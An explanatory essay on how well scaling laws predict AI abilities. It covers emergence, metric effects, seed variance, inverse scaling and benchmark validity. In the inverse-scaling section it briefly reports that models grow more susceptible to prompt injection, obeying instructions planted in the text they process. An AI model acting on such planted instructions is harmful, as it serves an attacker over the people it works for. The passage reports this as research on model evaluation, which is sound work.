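# Predicting which abilities AI models gain with scale: common sense, logical consistency, multimodal reasoning and online learning

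## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2020, researchers have had simple equations, called scaling laws, that relate a model's average error at this prediction to its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used to train it. The equations work well enough that developers use them to plan very expensive training runs. But they forecast only the average error, and someone deciding whether to rely on next year's model also wants to know whether its answers will contradict each other, for instance, or whether it will retain on Friday what a colleague told it on Monday. Researchers disagree about how well the average error can predict such behavior.

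### Pretraining, loss and the power law

A model consists mainly of millions to over a trillion adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm goes through a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that modern training sets contain trillions of tokens and that pretraining a large commercial model may take months.

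The loss measures how badly the predictions miss. For one token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came: 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.30 for 10%, zero for certainty. The average over a large sample of text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. It falls with computation along a curve of this form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

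C is the total computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations and commonly approximated as six operations per parameter per token. L(C) is the loss at the end of a well-tuned run of that size. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. The constant A scales the excess loss above E, and the exponent α sets how quickly that excess shrinks as C grows.

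In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted the curve without a floor and found an exponent of 0.050. On that fit, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published exponents and found values of about 0.05 in nearly every study that leaves out the floor.

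With a floor, E, in the equation, the exponent is larger because only the loss above E has to shrink. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) splits this excess loss into a part for model size and a part for data: L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants specific to this equation. Van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted values as E ≈ 1.69, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. If a developer divides computation optimally between N and D, the excess loss falls as a power of computation, with an exponent of ab/(a + b), or about 0.15.

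Suppose a model has a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. Ten times the computation multiplies the 0.25 by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which leaves 0.18 and a new loss of 1.87. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 15%. The equation predicts the size of this gain but not which predictions improve.

The law has predicted loss well in some cases. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using partial results from it, and the prediction was highly accurate.

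The fits are less reliable than a straight line on a graph suggests. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this advice partly to a training schedule that did not match the length of each run, and partly to the small size of most of the models. They found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed part of the Chinchilla data and found that the published equation describes it poorly. The numbers in the worked step above therefore illustrate the shape of the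 curve but are not reliable enough for planning a budget. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the fitted law also varies with the range of computation and the runs used to fit it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats it as a local empirical model.

### Three senses of scale

All of this concerns pretraining, and by 2026 "scale" covers two other kinds of spending as well.

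One is reinforcement learning, which usually comes after some fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers. The model attempts a task, and the algorithm makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely in future. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code compiles. Training on more attempts and more problems takes more computation.

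The other is computation at answering time. The developer leaves the weights unchanged and lets the model generate long intermediate reasoning, or several candidate solutions, before it gives a final answer.

Frontier models of 2026 use all three kinds of scale. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the standard sequence as pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on preferences and on checkable problems, and then, increasingly, extra computation for hard queries. Companies seldom publish the whole recipe, so outsiders cannot tell how much computation goes to each stage. Developers also trade one kind of scale against another. Meta trained its small Llama 3 8B model on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, though about 20 would have been efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Van Duijn and colleagues also cite work in which a smaller model beats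 a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks when its computation at answering time is well allocated, though they caution that such gains depend on the task. This makes forecasting harder, because L(C) in its usual form covers only pretraining, and two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with quite different abilities.

### A score and an ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its score describes how one system did on one test. A qualitative ability is one that people name by its kind, such as common sense. Saying that a model has such an ability makes a claim about tasks that nobody has set yet. Supporting that claim with a benchmark score requires a criterion, which is a stated rule for what counts as having the ability.

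GPT-3's arithmetic scores leave open whether the model can add. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the model, which has 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and tested it on sums written in plain text. It got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and they noticed that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a one. They took this as evidence that the model was calculating and had not memorised a table. A sceptic can reply that a model that understood carrying would also get the longer sums right.

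Those results are old, and the usual remedy since then has been a harness, which makes the question harder to answer. A harness is software that builds a model's prompts, calls outside tools and tracks the state of a task, and today's models often work inside one. If the harness passes a sum to a calculator, the answer will be right, but the score will measure the model and harness together.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

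GPT-3 was also the first well-known case in which a falling loss brought an ability that nobody could predict from the loss curve. The ability was in-context learning, in which a model improves by using examples or feedback in its current input, with no change to its weights. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits that input. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 short examples.

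Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each with no worked example, with one, and with many. In one task, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. The largest model recovered 8% of the words with only an instruction, 45% with one example, and 67% with a full set of examples. The task is so artificial that the training text probably did not contain it, although the team could not confirm this. Larger models also gained more from each added example than smaller ones did.

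The loss continued to follow its power law for another two orders of magnitude of computation, with at most a slight deviation. The loss curve does not show where examples in the prompt start to help a lot, or where two-digit addition goes from half right (at 13 billion parameters) to always right.

It would be wrong to call this a bolt from the blue. Earlier work had already shown a weak form of in-context learning, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test their guess that it would grow with scale. On most of their tasks it grew fairly smoothly. So they had the direction right in advance. The extent was another matter, and so was the range of uses that people then found. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen remarked that the standard benchmark results gave little hint of what the model could do, and asked: "How do we predict what emerges when?"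 (Emergence, in this field, is the appearance of an ability in larger models when smaller ones score no better than chance.)

Kaplan and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They compared the loss curve to economic growth, which can be smooth overall while giving no indication of which technologies lie behind it. Gwern's 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, suggests a mechanism: factual knowledge constantly lowers the loss, whereas sound reasoning only rarely helps predict the next token. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and cuts the loss on that token by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.0002, compared with 0.07 for the tenfold step worked out earlier. A skill of great interest to users could therefore appear anywhere within that step without visibly changing the loss curve.

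### From computation to economic effect

A forecast that begins with computation and ends with money has four links to cross.

1. From computation to loss: the fitted curve may fail outside the range of the training runs behind it, or under a different division between parameters and data.
2. From loss to task score: the average error over all text can fall while the score on a particular task stalls, jumps or gets worse.
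3. From task score to ability: a model can do well because the questions leaked into its training data or because the test rewards a shortcut.
4. From ability to economic effect: a real ability may change little if it is unreliable, if it costs more than the worker, or if it speeds up a part of the job that was never the bottleneck.

Lower loss did not always bring higher scores on a task called hindsight neglect. The prompt describes a series of bets and asks whether each was worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples, the good bets win and the bad ones lose. The final question breaks this pattern, for example with a good bet that lost, but the right answer still depends only on the odds. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that models began near chance and got worse with more computation, dropping below chance at around 10^22 training operations. OpenAI then found that GPT-4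 reversed the trend. A forecaster would not have predicted the decline from the loss or the recovery from the earlier scores. Alongside its accurate loss forecast, OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

In the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but warned that the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors. A high exam score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can write a law firm's briefs without inventing facts.

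### Four disputed abilities

Common sense is the knowledge that people rarely bother to state, for example that ice cream left in a hot car will melt.

Logical consistency means that a model's answers don't contradict each other. A model is inconsistent if it answers that the pharmacy closes before the bakery and, a few questions later, that the bakery closes first, regardless of when the shops actually close.

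Multimodal reasoning means drawing a conclusion from more than one kind of input, such as a picture and a question about it. In a 2023 example from OpenAI, a user showed GPT-4 photographs of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port and asked what was funny. GPT-4 answered that it was absurd to fit such a plug to a modern phone.

Online learning is lasting improvement from experience during use. For example, an office assistant who hears on Monday that a client wants invoices in euros writes Friday's invoice in euros without a reminder. OpenAI listed the lack of this ability among GPT-4's limitations. In 2022, Gwern predicted that models would simply gain it once they were trained continuously. He later annotated the prediction as well supported by research but "not used in practice yet". The harnesses of 2026 can instead store a note on Monday and put it back into the model's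 context window on Friday. People disagree about whether a model that relies on such notes has learned anything.

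## Emergence: sudden abilities and the choice of metric

As models grow, their loss falls smoothly, but their score on a particular task can stay at the level of guessing for one model size after another and then climb steeply. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether this steep climb comes from the models or from the way people score the answers. If it comes from the models, a forecaster has little evidence to use, because the smaller models' scores don't indicate how the larger one will perform. If it comes from the scoring, some other quantity may change more smoothly and might be easier to extrapolate.

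### The 2022 definition and its cases

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. They take the idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different", and summarize it as quantitative changes in a system producing qualitative changes in its behavior.

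Several of their cases come from BIG-bench, which *Beyond the Imitation Game* introduced as a collection of 204 tasks from 450 contributors. One of its arithmetic tests combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on this test across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters).

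The Gopher models showed a similar curve on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully where people often repeat falsehoods. The smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest, with 280 billion parameters and 5 × 10^23 training operations, scored more than 20% above chance.

In a third test, Word in Context, the model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained a larger left-to-right model, PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 operations. It beat chance, so greater scale was enough without the change in design.

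These models all date from 2020 to 2022, so their scores are out of date. The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters succeeded on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) were near chance. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this. A threshold such as 10^23 operations therefore applies to one model family and one training recipe.

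### The argument from the metric

A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the metric. They assume, based on scaling laws, that a model's chance of getting a single token right improves smoothly with scale. If the loss on a token falls as a power of model size, the probability of the correct token, which is e^(−loss), rises smoothly towards 1.

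The other premise is about scoring. Many tests use exact match, which gives one point if the whole answer is right and nothing otherwise. If an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then the chance of a point is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match (p^10) |
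|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The largest gain in per-token accuracy in the table, from 0.50 to 0.80, adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score. The gain from 0.80 to 0.95 is half as large but adds 49 points. On a graph of exact match, the second gain would look like the arrival of a new ability, although per-token accuracy never jumped. The middle column falls in proportion to the per-token error, so a score that counts wrong tokens shows steady progress.

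Using small tests and testing few model sizes both make the jump look even sharper. A model with p = 0.5 gets one answer in 1,024 completely right, so it has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, and a reader will conclude that it cannot do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four models in the GPT-3 family, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so any change between those two sizes appears on the graph as a single step.

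"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the GPT-3 family showed a jump on answers of four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right showed a steady improvement instead. With more test questions, which made smaller differences in accuracy detectable, every model in the family scored above chance even under exact match.

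For BIG-bench as a whole, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results. More than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Wei and colleagues had already written that exact match could make gradual gains look like emergence, but they called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that picking an option has a threshold too. If there are two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade for that question goes from 0 to 1.

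Researchers have also produced "emergence" on purpose by changing the metric. Small image-recognition networks improved smoothly at classifying handwritten characters. When the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of characters right, the same kind of network appeared to gain the ability suddenly.

The paper concludes only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and it does not rule out real ones. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he attributed the whole appearance of emergence to "the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the paper's narrower claim. They show that the metric can create a jump, and that it did so in the arithmetic case, where anyone can query the models and check.

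The formula p^L is also only an approximation, because it assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, and GPT-3's failures to carry a one are an example. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the sums, and on the other half, where it has to carry, gets each token right with probability 0.8. Its average accuracy per token is 0.9, so the table gives an exact-match score of 0.35, but the true score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.11, or about 0.55. Two models with the same average accuracy per token can have quite different scores on whole answers.

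### Thresholds that survive a smoother metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge the argument most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested copies saved during training on twelve sets of questions in English and Chinese. They then plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. At equal loss, the models got about the same scores whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight of the sets, but on the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exams in subjects from law to mathematics), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in each language.

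Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, including the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, and still found the threshold. All-or-nothing grading can't easily explain this, because if the model had slowly been getting better at telling right options from wrong ones, that probability should have risen gradually.

They also criticise the metric that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. This was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better. Take questions with four options, each of them correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything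 about the questions. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 would look like steady progress on a graph, and all of it would come from the model becoming less confident in its guesses. When Du and colleagues reread the published LaMDA graphs with this in mind, they judged that only the largest model had beaten guessing on the four tasks shown. (Their rereading depends on a hypothesis about how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the score.)

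Schaeffer and colleagues took emergence to mean sharpness and unpredictability. Du and colleagues found little sharpness, since scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. But the improvement was unpredictable, because a forecaster who had only the models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen flat scores under every valid metric. The 2.2 threshold is of limited use. It depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and on the mixture of training text, so it can't be applied to another company's model. It also became known only after some models had passed it.

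Some thresholds may come from the model's structure. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. A more lenient metric doesn't remove that minimum. It is much harder to justify the claim that something as loosely defined as common sense needs a minimum number of layers.

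### When only a complete answer is useful

Even where the metric does produce the jump, the jump may be what the user cares about. An editor can work with a draft translation in which one word in ten is wrong. A ten-digit bank account number with one wrong digit is worthless, and at p = 0.9 the model gets the whole number right only 35% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a job of ten steps in which any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If a company wants to know when it can hand over such a job, exact match is the right metric and usefulness really does rise steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. (Whether a score measures the ability it is named after is a further problem, called construct validity.)

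Where the curve is steep, a small error in predicted per-token accuracy causes a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a developer predicts that next year's model will get each token right with probability 0.97, and the true figure turns out to be 0.93. For ten-token answers, the developer would predict a score of 74%, but the model would get 48%. For 100-token answers, 0.97 gives about 5% and 0.93 gives less than 0.1%, while 0.999 would give 90%. Forecasting scores on long tasks therefore requires very precise predictions of per-token accuracy near 1.

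Fitting a smooth curve to existing results is also different from forecasting new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues already had the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter model when they drew their smooth lines. Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks, and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not work out from the loss the scale at which the scores would begin to rise. A forecaster needs to know which smooth quantity to track, how it will continue, and how it converts into the score. Later methods for predicting task scores are attempts to supply this information.

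### Luck between training runs

Most scaling graphs plot a single training run at each size, which hides another source of jumps. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from many seeds to see how much the outcome varies.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed on the 40-digit sums and one that did well. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore get a smooth line or a sudden jump,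 depending on the seeds.

This finding fits neither side's account well. To check whether exact match had produced the two groups, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two groups remained, so the difference between a model that can do the longer sums and one that can't was real. But the size at which a particular run succeeded depended partly on luck, and some runs succeeded at sizes where most failed. Models also needed a minimum depth, and those with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them.

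The evidence on language is thinner. Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, and gave its last layers new random weights. They then trained it further on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in, repeating the process with 80 random seeds. One group of the resulting models scored near zero because they did not answer in multiple-choice format. The other group scored 25% (chance) or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, all 80 scored around chance or above. The distribution of general training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so a forecaster could not have used it to predict the split on MMLU. Much of that split, though, reflects whether the models followed the format, which is a less interesting ability than answering the questions.

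In a grammar experiment, small models trained from scratch, rather than from a finished model, learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fit both the correct English rule and a cruder rule based on word order. Most of the six-layer models then applied the correct rule to every new sentence, and a few always applied the cruder one. All of these models had the same training text and number of layers.

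Nobody has repeated this at the size of a frontier model, and larger models may well be less sensitive to their seeds, as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen was. If the pattern holds at that size, a forecast near a threshold should be a probability, such as "seven in ten runs of this size will have the ability", and a company that trains only one very large model may or may not get the ability.

### Trends that point the wrong way

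On some tasks, extrapolating from the scores of small models predicts a decline where larger models improve. Hindsight neglect, the betting task on which models got worse with more computation before GPT-4 recovered, was one of eleven winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks where larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) describes tests of larger models on the eleven tasks. On six of them, scores fell and then rose with scale, forming a U-shaped curve.

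A plausible explanation for the U-shape is that the prompt contains an easier task alongside the real one. In hindsight neglect, the easier task is to copy the pattern in the examples, where every bet that won was a good bet. A small model does neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model can copy the pattern, which leads it to the wrong answer. A large model can work out the odds. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes both misleading examples and distracting easier tasks as consistent with a U-shape, but treats the GPT-4 result cautiously because GPT-4 may not belong to the same series as the earlier models.

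The prompt also mattered a great deal. In the study that found the U-shaped results, all eleven tasks showed a flat or U-shaped trend once the prompt included a single worked example. A forecast extrapolated from the original decline would therefore have applied only to models given the original style of prompt.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on a prompt injection task, in which the text a model is processing contains an instruction it should ignore. *Inverse Scaling* identifies susceptibility to such attacks as likely to keep getting worse. That seems reasonable, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's.

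Opposite trends can cancel out within one test. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in several tasks by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped, and then improved steadily. For a while these trends offset each other and the overall score stayed flat. The score rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to recover. If this is right, averaging removed usable information from some of the flat lines in the 2022 graphs.

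Inverse scaling persisted after the models of 2022. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed to make models do worse when they use more computation at answering time, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is in ordinary use. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tests open models with up to 405 billion parameters on existing benchmarks and reports inverse scaling on 115 problems, between 3.9% and 11.3% of those in each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. Some of this gap will be noise, because these problems were chosen for the large models' worse results. Still, average scores can rise with scale while scores on a noticeable minority of questions fall.

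### Which abilities, and when

As of 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly under a finer one. Either answer is defensible, and forecasters don't need to choose between them as long as they know that a curve's steepness depends partly on the metric and state the metric with their forecast.

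The choice of metric has much less bearing on which abilities will emerge. Researchers can replace exact match with a smoother score, such as a count of wrong tokens, only if they already have a task and its correct answers. They can't do this for abilities nobody has thought to test, and Wei and colleagues pointed out that the full range of tasks a model can do from a prompt is probably unknown. They did identify some prime candidates for future emergence: dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were still at chance, many of them involving abstract reasoning such as chess or difficult mathematics. But they had no method for predicting the order in which these abilities would emerge or the scale each would require.

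## What would count as having an ability

A prediction that AI models will gain an ability can't be checked unless it specifies a test for that ability. Even addition needs a specific test, because GPT-3's arithmetic scores were uneven enough that it would pass one reasonable test and fail another. Agreeing on a test is harder for a loosely defined ability such as reasoning. Researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, but a high score can be poor evidence of the ability a benchmark is named after, and audits in 2026 found large numbers of broken questions in some of the best-known benchmarks.

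### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, to check tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models and divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A model could get these problems right because it saw them in training, or wrong because it made an arithmetic error. In either case, its score would be weak evidence of how well it reasons.

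Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
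|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% (47.8% of these definitions are contested) |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes all its questions from datasets that were easily available | 12.3% |
| Uses exact match for at least part of the score | 81.3% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence for its construct validity | 53.4% |

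These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. And a benchmark with a poor write-up can still be a good test. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but are concerned that people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning.

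### Five requirements

Someone has to set the criterion for an ability before seeing the results. Once GPT-3's scores are known, an enthusiast can choose three-digit sums (80% right) as the test of addition, and a sceptic can choose five-digit sums (about 10% right). If they had agreed beforehand to require 95% accuracy across all sums of up to five digits, they would both have to accept that GPT-3 failed.

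The questions also need to cover the whole ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. The form of the answer can also narrow a test. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by someone who has helped select competition problems, reports that it is surprisingly hard to write creative problems whose answer is a number. A test made up of problems with numerical answers will leave out much of the creativity that proofs require.

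A model shouldn't be able to pass a test by taking a shortcut. The simplest shortcut is guessing, which earns 25% on questions with four options. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, mostly prevents guessing because its answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, who introduced it in *FrontierMath* (2024), put the chance of a correct guess below 1%. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, is harder to rule out. Bean and colleagues cite a significant drop in scores when models were given newly written questions similar to GSM8K's, which suggests that contamination had raised the original scores. Models can also answer some questions about pictures from the wording alone.

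Formal proofs leave less room for shortcuts. Epoch AI has put together 68 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But someone has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly, and Epoch warns that its translations may contain errors.

The criterion should separate the ability from the other demands of the test. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence. Another is to check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes experiments in which models often scored better with the second method. A model can follow grammar in its own predictions and still be bad at answering questions about it. The same problem arises whenever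 a test requires a special output format, as 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review did. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the format.

Finally, a claim that a model matches people needs a measured human baseline. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists had 4.5 hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19%, and the eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, which is above or below the human baseline depending on which figure is used. Models have since scored far higher than both figures. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of a corrected FrontierMath.

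Without a measured human baseline, people may compare the model with an imaginary person who never makes mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this error "anthropofabulation". For example, researchers might expect a near-perfect score from a model on a grammar test while excusing the mistakes that people make.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, which Millière and Rathkopf define as its capacity to meet the standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers readily consider that a model may succeed without competence, but tend to overlook that it may fail despite having it. They call this an anthropocentric bias,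 meaning that people apply human standards to models without good reason, and they describe two forms of it.

Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model's failure at a task always shows that it lacks the ability. In an experiment on deeply nested sentences, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

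A model may also have too little computation when it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal calculation before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights throughout, it ranked "jars" higher after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher after more. In other cases, one process inside a model interferes with another. For example, even after small networks trained on a form of addition had developed a general method, answers they had memorised earlier still caused errors on new sums.

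It is not always clear which demands are auxiliary. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but their scores fell when critics reordered the alphabet. The critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original researchers replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Both explanations fit the drop in scores. It would be fairer to do the counting for the model and check whether its scores recover.

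The other form of bias is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a success because the model didn't solve the problem as a person would. A model that has only memorised a table of sums can't add, because it will fail on sums outside the table. But if a model has a strange method that works on new sums, Millière and Rathkopf would say that it can add. On their view, the method matters only to the extent that it affects how widely the model succeeds. This seems right for forecasting, which aims to predict what a model will be able to do. But the test then has to include unfamiliar cases, since a memorised table and a general method produce the same answers on familiar ones.

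### Successes, failures and elicitation

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern repeats the slogan that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If a model produces a correct proof of an open conjecture, it has the ability to do so, but if it fails, a different prompt might have worked, and nobody can try every prompt.

A success shows that a model has an ability only if the test rules out shortcuts. One correct answer to a four-option question is weak evidence. Guessing would produce ten in a row only about once in a million attempts, but the model could still have seen the questions in training. Millière and Rathkopf therefore treat both successes and failures as provisional evidence, which later findings can overturn.

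A success also shows only that the model can do the task, not that it does so reliably. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the best results came from outputs that the model was unlikely to produce, so a user would seldom have seen it complete those tasks. If a company wants to hand its payroll over to a model, failures in normal use are direct evidence that it is unreliable, even if it might succeed with a better prompt.

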